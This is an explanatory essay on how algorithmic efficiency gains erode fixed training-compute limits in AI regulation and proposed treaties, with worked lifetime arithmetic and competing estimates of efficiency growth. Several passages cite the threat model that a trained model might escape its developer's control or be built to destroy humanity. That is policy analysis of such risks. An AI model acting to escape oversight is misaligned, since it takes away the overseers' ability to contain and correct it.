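# How algorithmic efficiency gains weaken fixed limits on AI training compute

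## Why limits on AI are written in units of computation

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to identify models that deserve regulatory attention, and several groups have proposed treaties that would ban training above a fixed amount. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. American lawmakers have favoured a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred trillion trillion steps.

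### What training compute is and how to count it

An AI model of the kind these rules address is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called an architecture. Training exposes the model to data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its outputs. Each adjustment requires arithmetic, and training compute is the total amount of arithmetic over the whole process. This total is easily confused with a computer's speed, which manufacturers give in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-review article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that analogy, a chip's speed corresponds to the car's speed.

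A training run's total computation is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the running time. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 5,000 of these chips would need between ten and eleven weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. Chips run below their rated speed in practice, so a developer who counts this way also has to know how much of their capacity the run used.

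The other method estimates the number of operations from the design of the run, since the size of the model and the amount of training data largely determine it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe both methods in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. They point out that compute is harder to estimate for complex architectures, and they call for a standard procedure. The Commission's guidelines accept either method and allow a 30% margin of error, according to PPC Land's trade-news report *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. That margin is small compared with the factor of ten between the legal thresholds.

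Developers use this compute in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large and varied body of text or other data, and picks up most of its general knowledge. Post-training is further training that shapes what the model can do, including reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs. Producing answers once the model is in use takes inference compute, which limits on training compute don't cover. One answer takes far less compute than training, but a model with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute for inference than for training.

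The existing rules disagree about which stages of training count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because downstream developers fine-tune the same model many times, and partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of pretraining compute and, except for one small robotics model, never more than about 14%. Those percentages describe models up to 2024, and the argument based on them would no longer hold if developers came to spend a large share of their compute on reinforcement learning. The EU AI Act counts everything a developer does before release to raise a model's capability, including generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler also report that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while using very few extra FLOP. Neither way of counting accounts for these gains.

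### Why it stands in for capability

The case for compute rests on scaling laws. As developers train a model with more compute, parameters and data, its average error in predicting unseen text, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, falls along a fairly smooth curve. Jared Kaplan and colleagues documented such curves in 2020, and companies use them to forecast a large model's prediction error from small experiments. The curves hold for fixed methods and data quality, so they can't give a precise forecast for the whole field while algorithms and data are improving quickly, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival and is among the most prominent advocates of a limit.

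The relationship between prediction error and practical ability is less regular. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. They may be right, but regulators often care about all-or-nothing results, such as whether an attack on a computer system works.

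The harm a model does also depends on more than its abilities, including how many people want to misuse it and how well society copes when they do. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy for risk, although they favour its use. The Commission also acknowledges in its guidelines that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as quoted in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a note by the law firm Slaughter and May.

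The reasons for using compute are still mostly practical, and the most important is that developers can estimate it before training begins. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, using optimistic 2024 prices and excluding staff costs. Companies plan purchases of that size carefully, so they know approximately how much compute a run will use before they start it. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining. Capability tests cannot be run that early because there is no model yet to test.

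Outsiders can also check how much computation was used. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can calculate the maximum FLOP the customer could have used. It doesn't need access to the customer's code or data. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Finding undeclared chips is much harder.

Compute is also hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark while keeping most of its ability, but training with less compute and the same methods produces a weaker model. Finally, because compute costs money, a high enough threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

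In 2024 the researcher Sara Hooker questioned compute as a measure of risk and warned that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler answer that algorithmic efficiency improves gradually, and that a crude measure is acceptable for a threshold that serves only as a first filter, since closer examination follows. This defence is reasonable for a filter but harder to apply to a rule that forbids training outright.

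### Why anyone would cap it

A compute cap forbids anyone to train a model with more than a stated number of FLOP. The argument for one is that developers can perhaps show, with current methods, that models are safe up to some level of capability, but not beyond it. A rule against capabilities above that level might not prevent harm in time, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, and testing it afterwards may be too late if its developers cannot contain it. A FLOP limit applies before the model exists and keeps training to a scale already known to produce tolerable models, until methods for showing safety improve.

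*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty along these lines by researchers at MIRI. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, defined as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The researchers say they would rather limit capability directly, and call computational resources "an available proxy". They also argue for acting before anyone trains a model that can do catastrophic harm merely by running. After that, governments would have to control every use of the model as well as the training of new ones, which would require far more intrusive inspection. The halt could end when, among other things, AI researchers had succeeded for years in making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.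 *Taking control* (2023), an earlier set of policy proposals, recommended a moratorium above the same threshold, 10^24 FLOP, with a regulated tier beneath it.

Scher and colleagues concede that a cap gives up beneficial uses of more capable AI, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, and opens some routes to authoritarian abuse. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. That principle counts against a ban, which is about the heaviest duty possible. A ban also prevents people from gathering evidence that might show it is unnecessary, because nobody may train the models they would need to test. The draft treaty eases this problem slightly by letting its technical body authorise exceptions above the cap, for purposes such as safety evaluations.

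Much of this disagreement depends on whether a developer can hold a dangerous model securely long enough to test it. If so, a filter followed by testing is better than a cap, because it lets harmless models through. If a finished model could escape its developer's control or be stolen, testing after training protects much less. Someone who is unsure could still favour a cap, because a needless cap can be lifted later, while an uncontained model may be impossible to recall.

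### Caps and reporting thresholds

The compute limits now in law are reporting thresholds rather than caps, so a developer may exceed them but then owes certain duties. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

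President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) adopted the 10^26 threshold and also counts any computation the developer later uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

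| Rule | Line | What follows above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | In law |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government on training, security and tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Published transparency reports and incident reports; a published safety framework from the largest companies | In law |
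| MIRI's example treaty, lower line | 10^22 FLOP | Training only with prior approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| MIRI's example treaty, upper line | 10^24 FLOP | Training forbidden | Proposal |

Developers must do more than report a training run above MIRI's lower threshold. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list. A separate clause forbids post-training with more than 10^23 FLOP, which is meant to prevent substantial upgrades to existing models.

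The proposed ban's threshold is thus a hundred times lower than that of California's disclosure rule. California's legislators wanted to watch the most advanced models while sparing smaller companies, so they set a threshold that few developers reach. Scher and colleagues want to keep all new training below the level of the strongest existing models. Their threshold is a little under the 3 × 10^24 FLOP they give for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025.

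A limit's purpose also determines how much it matters if the same number of FLOP comes to produce a more capable model. With a reporting threshold, the regulator stops receiving reports on models whose abilities would once have required enough compute to exceed it. Developers behind the frontier fall below the threshold first, while the leaders stay above it as long as they keep enlarging their training runs, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. The California Legislature anticipated a similar problem, finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

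The falling price of computation works in the opposite direction. Heim and Koessler note that it gradually brings smaller companies above a fixed threshold, so the threshold may need to rise. A reporting threshold can therefore become too high or too low, and a regulator who notices can adjust it. The EU Act requires the Commission to do so when technical progress makes it necessary.

A cap stops every training run at the same limit, so growth in compute cannot keep the strongest models above it. Each gain in algorithmic efficiency therefore raises the capability of the strongest model that anyone may lawfully train. Unless the rule adds a further check, it does not cover that model after training. Developers could all comply with the cap even after it no longer prevents the capability it was set to prevent.

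Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Kilotons measure the explosion itself, so the limit permits the same explosion today as it did in 1974. A rule written in FLOP limits the computation used to train a model, so it limits the model's capability only if a given number of FLOP produces roughly the same capability in later years as it did when the drafters chose it.

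## The arithmetic of a fixed cap

Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026 with 10^25 FLOP, and an equally good model would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP with the methods of 2024. The 2026 run then has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP relative to 2024, but an inspector would still count only 10^25 FLOP against the cap.

### Effective compute

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper by two OpenAI researchers, contains an early version of this idea. It estimates how much the models of 2012 would have to be scaled up, with more compute, parameters and data but no better methods, to match the models of 2018. Over those years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 300,000, and the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell by a factor of 25. Developers had more compute and used it more efficiently,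 so the researchers multiplied the two factors to get 7.5 million. They considered this estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper, partly because image classification may not represent the whole field.

A cap directly limits only one of these factors, compute. If governments had frozen the largest runs at their 2012 size, the 300,000-fold increase in compute would not have happened, leaving at most the 25-fold efficiency gain. Achieving that full gain would have required researchers to find the same methods without larger runs to try them on.

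For language models, the formula follows from two quantities that a developer chooses. One is the number of parameters, N, and the other is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, D. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, assume that better methods make a model perform as if N and D were both larger than they are, and that each of these apparent increases grows at a constant rate. The product of two quantities that grow exponentially also grows exponentially, so effective compute rises by the same factor every year. Call that factor a, the annual efficiency factor, and let t be the number of years since the reference date. A run that uses C FLOP then has

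effective compute = C × a^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (a = 3), a run of 10^26 FLOP provides 3 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute after one year, 9 × 10^26 after two and 2.7 × 10^27 after three. A fixed cap of 10^26 FLOP therefore permits three times as much effective compute each year as the year before.

The factor also applies to the compute that a fixed capability needs. A capability that takes R FLOP at the reference date takes R / a^t after t years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the same two views of progress: less compute for a given capability, or more capability for a given amount of compute. Both depend on how one measures performance. Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute is always relative to a chosen measure, such as prediction error or a benchmark score, so one model can have several effective compute values.

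### How long a cap binds

A cap is binding while it still prevents the capability that its drafters wanted to prevent. Suppose that this capability would take R FLOP with the methods available when the cap takes effect, and that the drafters set the cap at C. Their safety margin, M, is R / C. As methods improve, the requirement falls to R / a^t, and the cap stops binding when the requirement has fallen to C. At that moment a^t = M, and taking logarithms gives the lifetime of the cap:

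t = ln(M) / ln(a)

If the cap is 10^26 FLOP and a dangerous capability needs 10^27, then M = 10. At a = 3, the capability needs about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^26 after two, and 10^26 after about 2.1, at which point a developer can lawfully train the dangerous model. The cap lasts 1.3 years at a = 6, 10 months at a = 16 and under 7 months at a = 60. These values cover most of the range in dispute. Ho and colleagues estimated about 3 for pretraining between 2012 and 2023, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 to 60 for models of 2023 to 2025, with post-training included.

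Months until a fixed cap stops binding:

| Annual efficiency factor | Margin of 3 | Margin of 10 | Margin of 100 | Margin of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 6 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 46 |
| 16 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 60 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Each tenfold increase in the margin extends a cap's lifetime by about 25 months at a = 3 and about 7 months at a = 60. Doubling the lifetime requires squaring the margin. Choosing MIRI's proposed 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 makes the margin a hundred times larger, which adds a little over four years at a = 3 and about 13 months at a = 60. But from the first day, the lower cap also forbids every harmless model that needs between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP.

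Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A tenfold margin is used up after 3.3 halvings, so within that interval the example cap could last from 17 to 47 months.

Nobody knows R either, since nobody has trained the model. If the true requirement is a tenth of what the drafters thought, a margin of 10 is actually 1, and the cap doesn't prevent the model from being trained even at the start. R also depends on which models count as dangerous. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, includes models that can't do catastrophic harm themselves but could substantially help to build one that can. Such a model may need less compute, and including it would lower R and shorten the cap's lifetime. Negotiation also shortens the lifetime if the drafters chose their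 number at the beginning, because each year of talks divides the margin by a.

Sudden gains also reduce the margin. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of about a factor of 10 for post-training methods not yet invented. A fivefold gain, the low end of the range they report for existing methods, would cut a margin of 10 to 2, which lasts less than eight months at a = 3. A twentyfold gain, the high end, would use up the whole margin at once. MIRI's estimates already include post-training, so a drafter who starts from them would double-count these gains by subtracting them again.

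The table shows how long a cap binds, which is longer than the delay it causes. Without a cap, developers would also keep enlarging their training runs, by about fourfold a year if the past trend held. Suppose the largest run already uses 10^26 FLOP when the cap takes effect. At a = 3, the effective compute of the largest uncapped runs would grow twelvefold a year, and they would reach the dangerous capability after about 11 months. With the cap, this would take 25 months, a delay of 14 months. At a = 60, it would take about 5 months without the cap and just under 7 with it, a delay of less than two months.

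A fixed cap causes a much longer delay if algorithmic progress is slow. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year when the data and the size of the model are held fixed. This measure is narrower than a because it leaves out gains from better data, but if a were as low as 1.6, the example cap would bind for 4.9 years and cause a delay of about 3.7 years. Much of the disagreement over whether a fixed cap is worth having could therefore come from different estimates of a. The delay also depends on the growth of compute, which can't continue to increase fourfold each year indefinitely. If that growth slowed, the cap would cause less delay at any value of a.

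### Who gains from better methods

Better methods help both rich and poor developers, but in different ways. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment yields more performance over time, so the actors with the most money reach levels nobody had reached before.

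Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effect of efficiency gains with three kinds of actor, each with a constant budget: a large company at the frontier, a smaller company that trains models for its own products, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with a given capability. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches it first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. By that time the large company is far ahead. They conclude that the largest investors will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, and that society can use the time before others catch up to prepare. For example, the leaders might use their stronger models to find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

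A universal cap limits the performance effect. However much money a company has, it can't lawfully buy more than C × a^t of effective compute, which keeps it from reaching X for about 25 months in the worked example at a = 3. Performance at the cap keeps rising during that time, and the leading companies then pass X.

The access effect continues under a cap. The compute needed for every capability already possible below the limit keeps falling at the same rate. If training a model takes 5,000 Nvidia A100 chips ten to eleven weeks, training an equally capable one two years later would take about 560 chips for the same time at a = 3, or about 20 at a = 16. The cap keeps X from spreading this way only until someone can train it within the limit.

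Near the end of a cap's life, everyone who can afford the capped amount of compute and knows the best methods would therefore become able to train X at about the same time, unlike in the illustration. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern in fields with a performance ceiling, where the leaders stop pulling ahead and the others catch up. In the recognition of handwritten digits, for example, programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and further gains hardly mattered. A compute cap puts a similar ceiling on performance, but that ceiling rises every year as algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues also warn that during a long pause the access effect would enable more and more actors to build dangerous models, and that even strict worldwide oversight of compute might not fully prevent this.

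Losing the leaders' head start is a drawback of a cap if the main concern is misuse, because a responsible company could use that time to build defences. The head start would help little if the first model with dangerous capabilities could itself escape control.

Pilz and colleagues observe that the leading companies have become reluctant to publish algorithmic advances, which now spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs and independent rediscovery. The company with the best unpublished methods would therefore be the first to fit X under the cap. A regulator who estimated the value of a from public models would overestimate how long the cap would last.

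### Cheaper chips

In Pilz and colleagues' model, the amount of compute a developer can buy with a given budget depends on hardware, and the performance it gets from that compute depends on algorithms. A cap fixes the amount of compute. Falling chip prices change only what that amount costs, so they don't appear in ln(M) / ln(a).

Cheaper computing changes who can afford to train at the limit. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that computing performance per dollar doubled about every two years for machine learning chips. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the dangerous model in the worked example would cost about $700 million to train on the day the cap takes effect, and the cap would forbid it. After 25 months at a = 3, training it would be lawful and cost about $34 million if rental prices followed the same trend. Better algorithms account for a factor of ten in that fall, and cheaper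 computing for a factor of about two.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" beside algorithmic improvements among the reasons for amending the Act's thresholds. Heim and Koessler suspect a misunderstanding, because cheaper hardware doesn't change the capability that a given number of FLOP can produce. Under a cap, cheaper hardware lets more actors afford to train up to the limit, and inspectors would have to watch all of them.

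Epoch AI, a research group, uses a model to forecast when AI will cause a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The model multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and an algorithmic multiplier, and the forecast date is the year the result exceeds a required number of FLOP. A cap limits the product of spending and FLOP per dollar, but the algorithmic multiplier can still grow.

### What the formula takes for granted

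The lifetime formula assumes that *a* stays constant, that capability is a single quantity, and that efficiency gains are equally large at every training scale. Later evidence tests all three assumptions.

Ho and colleagues make the simplest assumption, that algorithms improve at a constant rate. But a cap might lower that rate, since researchers need compute for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as dependent on the compute spent on research, and allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) also suggests that restricting compute may slow the discovery of better methods. If so, a cap would remain effective for longer than the table indicates.

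Algorithmic progress might also run out. Epoch AI's model sets an upper limit on the total efficiency gain from algorithms, but such a limit keeps a cap effective indefinitely only if it is smaller than the safety margin. If methods could never become more than eight times as efficient, a tenfold margin would last forever. Epoch's default limit, taken from a poll of its own staff, has a median of a little over five orders of magnitude, so it would make almost no difference to any figure in the table.

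The level of capability that counts as dangerous can also change. Heim and Koessler argue that algorithmic efficiency determines only the fastest rate at which a threshold might need to fall, because society may become better at coping with capable models. Suppose that better defences raise the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous by a factor of 1.5 each year. At a = 3, the margin then shrinks by a factor of 2 a year instead of 3, and a tenfold margin lasts 3.3 years instead of 2.1. If the number of people trying to misuse AI grew faster than the defences improved, the margin would shrink by more than a factor of 3 a year.

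Each dangerous capability may also have its own R and a. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) shows that the measured pace of progress in image recognition can vary by around a factor of ten between easy and difficult targets. Better methods look less important on easy targets, because even old methods soon reach those targets with larger training runs. A dangerous capability is presumably a difficult target, so estimates of progress from easier ones may be too low.

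Hernandez and Brown give another reason to expect faster gains on abilities that no model has yet. The breakthrough that first makes an ability practical may enormously reduce the compute it needs before anyone can measure the reduction. They suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing system to match AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. A breakthrough of that size would use up a margin of 1,000 at once, whereas in the table that margin lasts more than six years at a = 3.

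The assumption that efficiency gains are the same at every scale matters most for low caps. Some methods have a fixed overhead that is worthwhile only in large training runs, so a small run would gain little from them. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which the scaling relationship itself changed, and these predicted held-out results nearly as well as the version they chose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could not test the assumption because its data covered too narrow a range of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. It could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale over a period for which the standard estimate is 22,000-fold. If that result holds at the scale of a low cap, the cap would weaken more slowly than a uniform value of a implies.

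## How fast efficiency has improved, and how it is measured

The lifetime of a fixed cap depends heavily on the annual efficiency factor, which researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from existing models. Some pick a level of performance and record the least compute any model used to reach it each year. Others fit an equation that predicts performance from compute, and attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this second approach to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth that capital and labour don't explain. The unexplained improvement also includes any errors in the equation. Central estimates of the annual factor range from below 2 to about 60, and much of that spread comes from choices of method.

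### AlexNet and the first language-model estimate

Hernandez and Brown counted the FLOP that neural network designs after AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, needed to reach its accuracy when trained from scratch. By 2019 the most efficient design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. That means the compute required halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times per year. AlexNet's training ran longer than necessary, which accounts for part of the gain. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training images, the gain would have been 30-fold, which lowers the annual factor only to about 1.6. A more serious weakness is that AlexNet's accuracy soon became easy to reach, so the estimate is probably too low.

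For language models, Ho and colleagues instead fitted an equation to data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, scored by log-perplexity on two standard collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. The 8-month halving time and the annual factor of about 3 come from this fit. Models grew over the same years in which methods improved, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two on error. In the fit, larger training runs account for somewhat more of the improvement than better methods do.

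The uncertainty is larger than the first version of the paper suggested. That version's 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to annual factors of about 1.8 to 5.3. The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS has the same central estimate, but its 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to annual factors of 64 down to 1.5. At those rates, a cap with a tenfold margin would last from 7 months to 6 years. The estimate also covers only pretraining, and its data stop before the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

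### One scale for many benchmarks

Regulators care more about what a model can do than about its log-perplexity. Benchmarks measure this more directly, but the best models usually master a benchmark within a few years or even months, so no single one covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind led by Anson Ho, combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this method with continuously updated data.

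The method assigns one number to each model, its capability, and one to each benchmark, its difficulty. It then assumes that

score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models took both tests. The team fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Since the scale has no natural zero or unit, they fixed both by reference to one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande. GPT-4, released in March 2023, comes out at 1.60 and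 GPT-5 at 2.65.

The frontier on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led by three points. Which model ranks higher can therefore depend on which abilities are counted, although the gap here equals less than three months of progress.

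To get from capability to efficiency, the team used a second equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this equation, k is the capability a developer gains from more compute with the same algorithms and data, and b is the quality of those algorithms and data. The team estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale, so the differences in their capability can be used to estimate the effect of compute alone. The average k was 0.168. The team then used this value to calculate b for every model, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. To gain 0.297 from scale alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, which is the paper's central estimate of the annual efficiency factor.

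Small changes in k change the estimate a lot because k appears in the exponent. The Llama 2 models give k = 0.20 and an annual factor of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give k = 0.12 and a factor of 20. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Across the three families, the range is 1 (no progress) to 50. Each family has only four models, and all twelve come from Meta, so the sixfold figure depends on how typical Meta's training recipes were.

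The team tried several other routes:

- Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure gave a factor of only 2.7 at the capability frontier, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This is probably too low, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and the calculation credits some of the methods to the compute.
- A regression on compute and release date together gave 20, with an interval of 7 to 40. It has the same difficulty in separating two things that rose together.
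- Following the models with the highest b, instead of the most capable ones, gave 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

They also compared models directly. Within each narrow band of capability, they found the first model and then each later one that had used less compute than any before it. A line through these models shows how fast the compute requirement fell. The yearly factor ranged from 2 to 400 across the bands, with a median of about 10. The team put this in an appendix as a sanity check because each line depends on so few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating that pair to a full year would give a factor of 5 to the twelfth power, or about 240 million.

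### Lines through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher of MIRI, the first author of its draft treaty, used this direct comparison as his main method. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks. For index scores from 5 to 65, in steps of 5, he found the models that had reached each score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. All the models date from 2023 to 2025.

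The lines give very different annual factors, such as about 2 at a score of 50, based on only two models, and about 30,000 at a score of 45. The median across the levels is 16, which means the compute needed halves every 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean, giving no weight to scores of 50 and above, where he had few models. It is 57, which he rounds to 60, or a halving every two months. When he kept only the models with the most reliable compute figures, the median fell to 13 and the weighted mean to 47.

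As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10^23 and did better on the benchmarks. That elevenfold reduction is equivalent to about 46-fold a year. He chose this pair partly because both models were near the frontier of efficiency at release, so the comparison reflects what good developers achieved rather than an average.

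His overall guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. This is lower than his weighted mean because he also took earlier studies into account. A tenfold margin would last about nine months at 20 a year, five months at 200, and more than three years at 2.

Several features of the method could push the result upwards. It always selects the model with the lowest compute, so errors that understate a model's compute are likely to end up on the line, while errors that overstate it usually drop out. In an early version of the analysis, a couple of wrong database entries raised the estimate to about 200. The data also contain few weak models from before 2023, so GPT-4 is the first model on the lines for scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, although models trained with less compute had probably reached some of those scores earlier. The compute figures generally leave out post-training,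 which Scher believes added less than 10% for most of these models.

### The objections to Scher's estimate

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, challenged the result in a public exchange with Scher. He first argued that it was due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. He thought both had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so any later model would look efficient beside them. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted mean fell to 44. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he thought the mean had fallen a lot for an analysis that dropped two models.

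He also thought the spread of the results discredited the method. If reasonable variations produce anything from almost no progress to factors in the thousands of trillions, the answer depends on choices that shouldn't matter. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the particular number, but replied that most of the results still lie above the factor of 3 he had believed before, so people should raise their estimates even if the evidence can't show by how much. This seems right for the median, which extreme lines barely affect. It is less convincing for the weighted mean, in which a single line with a slope of 30,000 counts as much as several ordinary ones.

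Shah also objected that developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and that the questions and answers of older benchmarks leak into training data. Either would make later models look more capable than they are, and so make their training look more efficient. Scher accepted both as limitations. The Rosetta Stone team ran a related test, comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. At the paper's value of k, 0.12 units is worth roughly a factor of 2 in compute. If all of that advantage had built up over two years, it would multiply the annual factor by about 1.4, far too little to raise it from 3 to 16. However, the test can't detect tuning that helps equally on all benchmarks.

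The last disagreement was about reasoning models, which produce much more text before answering, so they achieve high scores with modest training but need more inference compute. Shah argued that training compute is no longer a good measure of the resources a given ability requires. The newer of the two Qwen models, for example, took a tenth of the older one's training compute, but it produced about seven times as much text on the index and cost about eleven times as much to run at the prices Scher considered most accurate.

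Scher replied that reasoning training is an improvement in method like any other, and that running costs are small compared with what a malicious user could afford. He cited a study in which a language model developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Shah answered that today's models are far from catastrophically dangerous, and that costs do matter for the useful tasks they can currently do. Shah's point is strong for general claims about efficiency, but it matters less for a cap on training, since a developer who moves costs from training to inference stays within the limit. For a cap, tuning to benchmarks is the more relevant objection, because a model that has only learned to pass tests hasn't acquired the ability the cap is meant to prevent.

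Scher and Shah ended up closer than their argument suggests. Both forecast the least training compute that any model would need by 29 September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model that had taken about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP a year earlier. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of about 13 times, with an 80% interval of about 4 to 63 times. Shah expected this measure to overstate true progress, but he agreed that threefold a year is too low for the rate at which later models catch up with earlier ones.

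### How statistical assumptions move the estimates

In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the whole set of estimates, including his own, in a newsletter for Epoch AI. The error bars on the pretraining estimates ran from about 1.1 to 300. He attributes this wide range mainly to a lack of data. Such studies need a release date, a capability score and a compute figure for every model, but developers often don't disclose compute, so the estimates have to rely on statistical assumptions instead.

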